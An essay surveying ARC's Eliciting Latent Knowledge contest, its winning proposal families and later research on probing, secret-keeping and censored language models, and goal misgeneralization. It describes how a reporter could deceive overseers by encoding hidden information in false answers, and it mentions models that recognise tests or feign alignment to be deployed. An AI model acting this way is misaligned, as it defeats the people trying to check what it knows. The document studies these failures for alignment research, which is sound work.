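ARC listed nine features of a situation in which ELK seems particularly hard. An entry had to work when all nine were present, or include an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. Several of the features exist to defeat a particular strategy.

Honest translation can take far more computation than simulating a person. If the predictor tracks every particle in the vault, finding the diamond may mean searching much of its model of the vault, while working out what a person would think of the video takes little computation. Developers who penalize slow reporters will then get one that simulates a person instead of one that translates honestly.

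Developers could also penalize reporters that read the later parts of the predictor's computation. The predictor often computes that the thief will take the diamond long before it finishes forecasting the video, so an honest reporter can answer from the early parts, while a human simulator needs the video. But this penalty favours the human simulator when the predictor computes early on that the thief will feed the camera a recording, and only later whether the thief gets the diamond, because the early parts then determine what people will believe but not what is true.

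The list also includes the possibility that no later action would reveal a successful attack, because the cameras and controls now lead to a convincing simulation of the vault. And an attack people can't detect may share nothing they can recognize with the attacks they can detect, not even its first steps. The owner therefore can't rely on checking again later, or on a reporter trained on detectable attacks.

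Anyone could rule out an ELK strategy by describing a situation in which it would fail, whereas physicists needed measurements to rule out Wien's formula for black-body radiation. ARC acknowledged that such situations might or might not arise in practice, so a strategy that fails only when all nine features are present might still work on every model that anyone builds.

The demand for generality put off at least one reader, who asked whether a strategy had to work for nearly any model design and nearly any question. The answer was yes, approximately. The reader had already written that the problem was unsolvable under such constraints and not worth attempting, but that a looser version might be worth trying.

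### What ARC hoped to see

ARC also told entrants that it was most interested in approaches where the loss depends on the structure of the model as well as on its answers. It suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box" in this way. It could still imagine a clever way to solve ELK by penalizing behaviour alone, but it would hold such entries to a higher bar.

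A group of entries that relied on better evaluators helps explain this guidance. Suppose developers collect answers from a careless evaluator, H(1), then from a more careful one, H(2), and so on up to H(10), hoping that a reporter trained on this sequence will generalise to the truth. The reporter might instead generalise only to H(12), an evaluator more careful than any in the training data who still misses some attacks. If imitating H(12) is easier than translating the truth, nothing in training favours the truth. If the developers labelled each answer with its evaluator's number, the reporter would probably learn what an evaluator with a given number tends to say, and it could behave badly when given a number that could never have come up in training.

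Many other entries used AI assistants to help people produce better labels. ARC's human simulator already imitates people with as much of this help as possible, so these entries needed a new argument that imitating such well-informed people would be too slow or complex, or that those people would always be right.

Better sensors were also a popular idea. In the discussion, one newcomer proposed attaching a chip to the diamond that keeps sending a signed and time-stamped signal. Another reader replied that a thief could slice off the piece with the chip and steal the rest. The newcomer then suggested covering the diamond with chips, or making the chips so fragile that a diamond cutter would break them. ARC said it was generally interested in the case where nobody can prevent tampering with sensors, so working chips, like the forty cameras, could protect the diamond without counting as a solution.

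ARC's goals for the contest help explain its rules. ARC said that a major purpose was to help people understand its research methodology, and that trying to solve ELK in the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who was on ARC's board, urged people to enter and wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

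In the comments, an ARC employee gave rough benchmarks for applicants. The employee wrote that a newcomer to alignment with a technical degree would be a pretty good fit for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, though people who took longer might be good researchers too. Many existing researchers, the employee added, could probably do it in less than an hour.

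An employer can reasonably prefer people who are good at its kind of work, and a test that rewards skill at ARC's game is well suited to finding them. It is less suited to ranking ideas by how much harm they would prevent.

### The winning families

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. ARC counted eight winners, but its list has only seven names. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the board.

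ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The awards totaled $274,000 including the honorable mentions, and the 32 prizes averaged about $7,800.

ARC sorted the winners into six families. The last column of the table counts the people or teams ARC listed under each family, including Karnofsky, who appears in two.

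| Family | The hope | How it can fail | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Truthful answers are the most useful ones | The reporter hides a code in false answers | 16 |
| Penalize reading many parts of the predictor | The two reporters need different parts | Fewer parts may be enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters for ever stronger predictors | Small updates keep an honest reporter honest | The predictor starts using a wholly different way to predict | 3 |
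| Compress the predictor's state | The compressed state no longer reveals what people will believe | The compressor itself simulates a person | 2 |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | Answers should change little when the world changes little | A tiny change inside the predictor can stand for a large change in the world | 1 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | Changing one answer should change the others sensibly | The reporter notices the intervention and plays along | 1 |

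ARC also describes a seventh idea among the prizes but lists no winners for it. The predictor would hand part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms, which should give the predictor a reason to describe the situation truthfully. But the predictor might get more work out of that AI by inventing a situation, such as one where a computer in the corner of the room happens to be running the calculation the predictor needs.

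Sam Marks's ingenious proposal, the only one listed under continuity, was to penalize sudden changes in answers between similar cases. For example, suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond still in place. He makes ten attempts, taking one second to raise the screen on the first and half as long each time after that. By the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens in the vault is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth, so the penalty would catch it.

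The penalty has to measure how much the world has changed, though, and the obvious proxy is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state means. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

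All six families fit ARC's guidance, since none relies on better data alone. They also all have known counterexamples, so none of the winners solved ELK. The families may fit the guidance because ARC correctly saw where progress was possible, or because entrants followed the advice and ARC judged them by it. The results are consistent with either explanation.

### A reporter that another AI can use

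The largest family of proposals grew out of the simpler idea that developers could reward a reporter for giving varied answers, since only the direct translator's answers change when a theft leaves the video unchanged.

A dishonest reporter can vary its answers too. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video. It will sometimes say the diamond is gone, regardless of whether it is. ARC had already listed this strategy as a counterexample, so the best entries of this type received only an honorable mention.

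The natural next step is to reward answers for being useful as well as varied. In the most common version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to estimate the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores well if the estimate is accurate. Random answers should help the second AI much less than true ones would, especially if its computing power is limited.

The reporter can still cheat by using a code. It could vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose there are 20 such questions, unrelated to one another, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. A truthful answer then carries

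−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Twenty truthful answers carry about 9 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses each "yes" or "no" as a symbol in a code can send 20 bits, so it is more useful to the second AI than an honest reporter.

Entrants made this harder by removing differences in wording or allowing only short answers, and by requiring the answers to agree with one another. If the reporter answers that the guard left the building at noon and stayed away, it can't also answer that he was in the vault at one o'clock.

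In response, the breaker imagined a reporter that puts its code into its choice of a whole consistent story. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter can freely make up what is happening on the far side of the moon because no other answer depends on it. Developers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves much about the vault uncertain, including whether tampering has happened. The reporter can use its answer to that question as part of the code, which makes the answer the owner most needs useless.

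The award depended on how pessimistic the breaker had to be to defeat an entry. ARC thought the simple code was essentially always available, so entries that this code defeated earned a $1,000 honorable mention. Other entries forced the breaker to assume that a code could be hidden in a consistent story, which might take too much computation to be possible. ARC regarded this as a substantive further pessimistic assumption, and these entries won prizes of at least $5,000.

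This is a sensible rough guide, since a strategy that fails only under stranger conditions is often less likely to fail. But it can rank strategies in the wrong order. Suppose strategy A fails only in a situation on the list that has a 5% chance of arising, while strategy B survives everything on the list but fails in a new situation that has a 60% chance. Under the basic rule, B wins a prize and A does not, although A is far more likely to protect the diamond.

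ARC wrote that many entries with interesting ideas had not met the condition for a prize, and that not receiving one "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". It also admitted making fuzzy judgement calls, applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and making mistakes it had no time to correct. These caveats limit how far the list of winners can be used as evidence about which approaches to ELK are good.

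### Why the proposals were so alike

When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible strategies. Afterwards it reported that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. About 90% of the proposals fell into fewer than 20 families.

The winners were more alike than one would expect from the number of families. ARC listed 29 entries under the six winning families. Two of these entries picked at random have about a 34% chance of coming from the same family, compared with about 14% if the 29 had been spread as evenly as possible.

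The entries may look alike partly because of how ARC sorted them. ARC grouped them into families by the counterexamples that defeat them, so two quite different ideas that fail for the same reason could end up together. The first family, for example, includes both a reporter that helps an AI guess the predictor's state and one that helps an AI defend the sensors. Sorting the entries by method might have shown more variety.

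If there was real convergence, the problem statement could have caused it. Entrants had to address nine listed features, and they knew that ARC preferred strategies that look inside the model. They also had the report's own strategies to build on. Several entries that penalize a reporter for reading too much of the predictor are variations on a penalty that ARC had already described. Karnofsky considered it an advantage that the report supplied several example moves, because people find it easier to do something they have seen done.

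Or the problem may have few natural approaches. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so a strategy has to rely on some other difference between them. They differ in which parts of the predictor they read, how much computation they need, and what their answers reveal. Someone who had never heard of ARC might make the same short list. If so, the convergence is a useful discovery about ELK.

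Entrants also read each other's work and talked to each other. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an earlier prizewinner estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't first read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize money, and believed that ARC had done so. He calculated this share using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, and half the idea's value if it comes second, because it doubles the chance of the idea, so the average is a quarter.

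ARC had already thought of most of the approaches, but this doesn't favor either explanation. Because ARC wrote the statement, its ideas would match the entrants' whether the statement or the problem itself shaped the approaches.

Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning people with similar training to three groups. One group would get ARC's report and the contest rules. Another would get the story of the vault and a description of the harm, with no sample strategies or guidance. A third would get the full report, but with a rule that ranks strategies by their chance of working. Half of each group would work alone and half would share drafts. People who did not know which group a proposal came from would then sort the proposals into families by method, and the researchers could compare how often two proposals from the same group fell into the same family.

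If people in the second group who worked alone still produced the same few families of proposals, the problem itself would be the best explanation. If their proposals were much more varied, the report or its rules must have narrowed the search, and the third group would show how much of the narrowing came from the success test. A large difference between people who worked alone and those who shared drafts would suggest that discussion was a cause. The real contest had only one version and let everyone talk, so its results fit all three explanations.

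### What entrants got out of it

Entrants mostly described learning ARC's way of thinking, as ARC had intended. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK. He said he had not found anything he would be excited about as progress on alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it. His proposals would still have won $15,000, which suggests that entrants could win prizes without expecting their proposals to reduce the danger.

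Another entrant who commented under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a manager with no background in technical safety research, took a week off work. His strategy handled the relevant counterexamples in the report but failed on a very similar one. He thought he had learned most of what he could in three days, and that his strategy had not brought humanity noticeably closer to solving the problem.

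One entrant who won nothing proposed training many reporters and giving them random inputs. Honest reporters should be rarer than human simulators, so the entrant hoped to find them among the outliers. In the discussion of the results, someone pointed out that human simulators can differ from one another in exponentially many ways, and that each kind might be more common than the honest reporter. An outlier would then probably be another human simulator. The entrant accepted this and called the approach an interesting dead end. The objection would matter just as much to someone who only wanted a strategy that would probably work, so it did not depend on the worst-case standard.

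The contest also reached people who were new to the community. One winner wrote that they had been on LessWrong, one of the forums where ARC announced the contest, for only about a month, and that the prize was an incentive to try harder. This doesn't show that the contest attracted people from other fields, since someone new to the forum may have years of experience in machine learning. A software engineer with 15 years of experience, almost none of it in machine learning, said it was the first time he had felt able to contribute to alignment. Another reader found so many unfamiliar terms in the list of counterexamples that continuing began to seem overwhelming, and wished for a class with a teacher.

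The entrant who later objected to the worst-case standard gave the fullest account of the contest's effect on others. The entrant described a small subculture in Berkeley in January and February 2022, with weekend retreats on ELK and people exchanging strategies over meals. A friend moved there at the entrant's invitation to work on the problem, and later worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The entrant credited this shared culture with a better understanding of alignment and with new collaborators, but was also sympathetic to the view that ELK reduced independent thinking. The account gives no example of an idea dropped because of ELK, and such ideas would be hard to find because people rarely write down what they did not work on.

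In July 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* introduced ELK to a wider audience as "a technical report / contest / paradigm". Some people who learned about ELK this way did not know what it assumed. The entrant from Berkeley heard them ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, how anyone would get a very capable predictor that had not already overpowered humanity, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too. Christiano answered some of these questions in comments after the report came out.

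## What later work did with the two problems

Researchers who took up ELK after the contest did not have to follow ARC's rules, and the best-known experiments dropped the strictest one, the worst-case standard, under which a method fails if any scenario could defeat it. The researchers ran their methods on real language models and measured how often they found the right answer. Researchers working on inner alignment made a similar change. They still studied the failure in the maze but stopped assuming that the model searches. ARC kept the worst-case standard but moved to a different problem.

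### Truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from a worry much like ARC's, that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues wanted to read the answer to a yes-or-no question from the model's activations, the numbers each layer of its network produces as it reads a text, without using the model's own answer or any correct answers supplied by people.

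Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question they give the model one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts and of all the "no" texts, so that the final word does not give the pair away. A small classifier, called a probe, then turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two texts are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

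(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that without learning anything, so the second term penalizes that output.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

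The experiment kept ELK's central assumption, that a model can have knowledge that its answers don't reveal, and its assumption that people can't always supply the correct answers. It dropped the worst-case standard. ARC's breaker would have quickly found a counterexample, because a person who believes a statement also disbelieves its negation. If a probe reports what a person would believe, and the person wrongly believes that the diamond is safe, then p⁺ is 1, p⁻ is 0 and the loss is zero. The same holds for a probe that tracks any other property that exactly one text in each pair has. The method finds the truth only if the truth is easier to find than these other properties. That seems to have been the case often enough in these models for the method to be more accurate than the models' own answers.

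### Alice and Bob

In most of those tests, the models had not been trained to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers can contradict their latent knowledge. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the text contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78 and denies that it is 68.

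A probe trained on texts with Alice's name could learn to track either the truth or the model's upcoming output, because the two match in those texts. ELK has the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, with Bob here as the mistaken human. But in this setup, researchers can find out which one the probe learned by testing it on Bob's texts.

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's texts scored 0.87. The best of the probes under test scored 0.79. It therefore recovered

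(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

of the gap, which comes to 75% before rounding. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89%.

This is the first strategy in ARC's report, which is to train on questions that people can answer and hope for honest answers to the rest. The breaker defeats it in the opening round of the game, but it worked about three quarters of the way on these models. The bad reporter also appeared in the later layers, where some probes copied what the model was about to say, so people who use the method have to choose a layer carefully. In an old description of the worst-case method on its website, ARC concedes that the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", and probes on middle layers look like such a strategy.

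Mallen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, although its ability to use unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage. On one model, a mixture of differently phrased questions also cut its recovery from 67% to nothing, while the best method that uses labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

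The team also measured usefulness differently from ARC. In their view, a method that is no more accurate than the model's answers or the human experts can still help if it makes different mistakes. ARC's success test doesn't count this as a benefit.

The experiment has an acknowledged limitation. Nobody can grade answers to questions that defeat all human experts, so the "hard" questions had to be hard by some measure but still have known answers. The models had also learned to give the right answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which encouraged them to represent it in an easily accessible form. A model never trained to report a theft truthfully might represent the truth about it in a form that is harder to extract.

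### Models that keep secrets

In more recent experiments, researchers give a model something to hide and an auditor tries to find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training texts or the instructions, so the model had to infer it from the descriptions. The team recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this work to three families of secret-keeping models, improved auditors' success rate on them, and released them as a public benchmark.

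A model trained to hide one word for an experiment may hide it in an unusually simple way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) instead studied concealment that no experimenter had designed, using Chinese language models that give false or misleading answers on politically sensitive subjects. Three methods most reliably made the answers more truthful: leaving out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, putting a few worked examples before the question, and training the model further on general examples of honesty. The most effective methods also worked on large models such as DeepSeek-R1. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true detected lies almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

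That last result would make little sense in the SmartVault, where the question is whether anyone can trust the reporter's answers about itself. The method worked here because the developers had trained the models to avoid certain answers, not to keep lying when questioned further. Developers can learn something useful from the experiment about existing models, but little about a model that would lie to every questioner.

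Other teams changed the reporter's design. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces ELK's separate reporter with a second persona inside the model, which has direct access to the model's internal states. *Seamless Deception* (2026) does without internal access. Its auditors ask a model for short stories on unrelated subjects, and a classifier uses style to predict whether a concealing model wrote each one. If the classifier flags most of the stories, the auditors conclude that the model is hiding something. They may still not know what it is hiding, so this method answers a narrower question than ELK's.

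*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) stays closest to ARC's vocabulary and keeps both the direct translator and the human simulator. It trains a model on judgements from evaluators of different quality, tells the model the quality of each judgement, and then asks the trained model for an ideal evaluator's judgement. Entrants in ARC's contest had proposed much the same method, and ARC's counterexample about unfamiliar levels of evaluator applies here too. Four years after the contest, researchers were treating how often that failure happens in a language model as the empirical question it is.

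### ARC's own route

In late 2022, ARC instead turned to a new open problem, which it called "currently central" to its approach to ELK. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out this problem, which on the surface has nothing to do with vaults or reporters.

Mathematicians often treat two things as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which makes a pair more likely, and this and similar corrections bring the estimate to about once in 145. This reasoning is not a proof, and a better argument could overturn any step, but the result agrees well with counts of actual primes. Christiano and colleagues asked for a "heuristic estimator",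 a general procedure that takes in arguments of this kind and returns an estimate, accepting sound arguments but not spurious ones.

ARC's approach to ELK, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, relies on explanations of the predictor's forecasts. Ordinarily, the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room, and a good explanation of the forecasts would reflect that. If a plan leads to the same picture because someone has put a screen in front of the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies, and the owner gets a warning. This method doesn't require translation into human terms, so it avoids the choice between the two reporters.

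Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version, recording how the probes in all the layers responded to Alice's easy questions and flagging any question whose pattern of responses was unusual. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. ARC's researchers want something stricter. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent post by a member of ARC who speaks only for himself, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that it is now mostly on hold. The post does not discuss the Alice and Bob experiment, but that experiment would presumably not satisfy the post's author, since a detector can flag an unusual pattern without anyone having explained the usual one.

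ARC now focuses on the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any desired precision, some method can estimate the network's average behaviour from its parameters at least as well as running it on random inputs would. The method may not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

The post illustrates the rule by estimating an average score for the whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000, which gives an estimate of 0.04. The other method assumes that the unchecked numbers cancel out, so it divides the surplus by the full billion and gives about 0.00000004. The true average is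 very close to zero, so the sampling estimate mostly reflects which numbers happened to be checked. Similarly, a model that behaves well in 1,000 tests might have learned to recognise tests, and ARC does not want to base its estimate of the model's behaviour elsewhere on those 1,000 cases.

This version keeps the worst case in a changed form. ARC states the conjecture for networks with random parameters, but training makes a network far from random, so the method needs advice about the structure that training has added. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with feasible computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's parameters were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and note each new structure as it appears, whereas the reporter in ELK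 read a predictor that already existed.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, gives the latest statement of its problem in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from the predictions. ARC is betting that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first claim is very likely true but puts the chance of the second below one half. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and thinks ARC may well know within a year if the bet fails.

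Several of ELK's assumptions remain, including training by gradient descent and a limit on the extra computation. The request for truthful answers is less central. Instead of a stolen diamond, Christiano describes models that seek reward while avoiding penalties, or that pretend to be aligned so that people will deploy them, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues feared in 2019. ARC has also launched a new contest for better ways to estimate the average output of small random networks. Entrants can compare their methods by accuracy and computation used, without needing a breaker to think of a story in which a method fails.

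Christiano, the main author of the worst-case standard, is not asking most of the field to adopt it. His post does not discuss the probing papers and their experiments on real models by name, but he sorts most current alignment research into shaping how models generalize, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting misalignment. He calls it great work that could still all break down. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance of this before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC as a backup for that case. In a footnote, he adds that he underrated scientific understanding of AI systems in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment research.

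A critic in the discussion of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, thought even ARC's own share of the work suffered from the builder–breaker style. People who defend such work often try to assume nothing about real models, because they fear that any assumption will fail once training pushes against it. The critic replied that some assumptions stay true when a system changes a little, and that modern field theory grew out of studying real materials and noticing which assumptions did. The critic suspects that physicists would have made no progress if they had insisted on analysing every conceivable magnet. ARC's respondent called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda so far and agreed that ARC had in the past focused too much on one narrow idea of what an explanation is, but still defended the search for a mathematical theory over explanations in the form of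 a story.

### An agent that runs past the coin

The inner alignment problem was restated sooner, with help from the people who first stated it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted to produce the failure in a real network. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only way to earn points is to reach the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

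Then the team put the coin in random places. The agent was still good at dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, but it used that skill to run to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. To see how much the coin still mattered, the team worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could only be hit by accident. The real agent missed it somewhat less often than that, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

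Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and more randomness helped further. Another team reports in *CoinRun* (2023) that it corrected the goal without adding any such levels to the training set. Its agent kept learning on the new levels, where it received no information about reward.

Besides the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's two outputs, which share most of one network. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how many points are still to come, which guides the actor's training. In tests on 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The team then made the end wall permeable. An agent pursuing what the critic valued would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it kept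 going right and passed through.

The programmers had rewarded the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor went right. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a model's goal from its internals. The critic is the part of the network that looks most like an objective, and a person who relied on it would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Under the 2019 definition, the critic was never the mesa-objective, because the agent does not use it to choose moves. But anyone who keeps that definition then has to find another objective in the network or accept that this failure happened without one.

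Langosco and colleagues take no side, and their definition depends only on behaviour. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new setting while its actions look more like the pursuit of some other reward than like a fixed set of reactions. They state that this can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address it. Hubinger evidently did not see this as a break with his work, since the team thanked him for guidance throughout the project and based one of its experiments on an idea he had published. In that experiment, a mouse trained on cheese in the top right corner of a maze goes to that corner even after the cheese has moved.

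*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) removed another restriction by defining the problem for every kind of learning system, not just reinforcement learning. The definition also requires that the model could do the intended task in the new setting after brief tuning, which distinguishes a wrong goal from a missing skill. The paper explicitly drops the "structural assumptions" of Hubinger and colleagues and treats a model that searches as one special case. Most of its examples would be hard to describe as a search with an explicit objective.

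| System | Training | New situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game agent that collects apples and can pick up shields | Games of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Games of 200 steps, in which the monsters soon die | Went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Game agent that cuts down trees | Constant learning, at first with plenty of trees | Its own growing skill makes trees scarce | Cut down nearly all of them before learning restraint |
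| Agent that visits coloured spheres in a set order | A partner who knows the order | A partner who visits them in the wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
| The language model Gopher | Ten sample problems, each with two unknown quantities | A problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2 | Asked "What's 6?" |

The spheres example is the most striking because the agent could see that it was losing points. Nobody had designed that test to produce the failure. Many of the other examples were constructed deliberately, and Shah and colleagues admit that such examples reveal little about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They suggest measuring it, for instance by varying features that never changed in training and counting how often a wrong goal appears.

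Training on more varied situations fixed the agent with the shields, as it had fixed the CoinRun agent. But Shah and colleagues also list conditions that hardly change while developers train a model, such as cheap clean water in rich countries and the absence of a world war, and no one can vary all of them.

### Looking for the search

Even if the failure can happen without search, it still matters whether trained networks search. Researchers have looked for search mostly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Earlier teams had trained a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from each step to the next, to play the game. Showing this network the opening position ten times before it moved raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%, which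 suggests that it uses the extra time to plan ahead.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside such a network. They could predict its moves about 50 steps ahead from its activations, and the plan causally affected those moves. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. They also showed that training rewards the network for walking in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the network, each of which records how strongly the network favors moving in a certain direction, either soon or further ahead. It also examined the connections that extend a path from one square to the next.

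The network learned this planning in training and was not programmed to do it, which supports the 2019 forecast that training can produce something like a search when search helps with the task. Sokoban has many possible positions, so it also fits the toy model in which search is useful. It is less clear whether the network meets the 2019 definition. A record of the path the network will take is a plan, but the definition also requires the network to compare alternatives using an explicitly represented objective. On a loose reading, the strength of each leaning could count as a score, while a strict reading would require a separate standard that does the scoring.

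Sokoban is also a favourable place to look for planning. Researchers chose the game because it requires planning, and they chose this kind of network because they already agreed that it plans. Language models are a harder test and matter more. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models wrote rhyming couplets, and found that it often represented candidate words for the end of the second line before it began writing that line. When they suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a different line that ended in another. This is planning a few words ahead with more than one option, and it is some way from search that serves a lasting goal. Newer models also compare options in the reasoning they write before an answer, which people can at least read.

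Hubinger and colleagues warned about a model that searches for ways to achieve the wrong goal, and neither group of experiments demonstrated one. The CoinRun agent had the wrong goal, but nobody showed that it was searching. The Sokoban network did plan, but for the goal its programmers had rewarded.

### Easier problems and missing ones

Later researchers were able to drop the assumptions in both problem statements, and they published their results under the old names or similar ones. This does not show that they solved the original problems by other means. A method that passed ARC's test would also find Bob's hidden knowledge, but the best probe for Bob would fail ARC's test. The experiments on ELK therefore address an easier problem, which may or may not be the one that matters for a powerful AI. ARC's standard was stricter than necessary if truth stays easy to find as models grow, but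 if it becomes harder to find, the probes will stop working when people need them most.

Goal misgeneralization widened the definition to cover agents with habits as well as agents that search, so a complete solution would have to deal with both. The published remedies deal mainly with the simple cases, and Shah and colleagues discuss the deceptive model only as a hypothetical. Langosco and colleagues point out that the new definition also excludes some cases, because a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power in familiar situations, while goal misgeneralization, as they define it, occurs only in unfamiliar ones.

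Counting these published restatements also cannot show how many approaches ARC's original statement of ELK discouraged. Suppose ten groups had an approach that did not fit that statement, and three of them restated the problem while seven moved to another subject. The literature would contain three restatements, just as it would if the other seven groups had never existed.

The people who succeeded were mostly close to the originators. Hubinger advised the CoinRun team. Three members of Shah's team, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma, had entered ARC's contest together. Sam Marks, one of the contest's winners, later helped show that language models represent truth and falsehood in a simple geometric form. They knew the arguments behind each assumption, which makes it much easier to see which assumptions a new experiment can drop. A statistician who had only heard that ELK was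 an unsolved problem with a worst-case standard would have had less reason to think measuring an average was allowed.

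## Experiments on how a problem's wording changes the solutions offered

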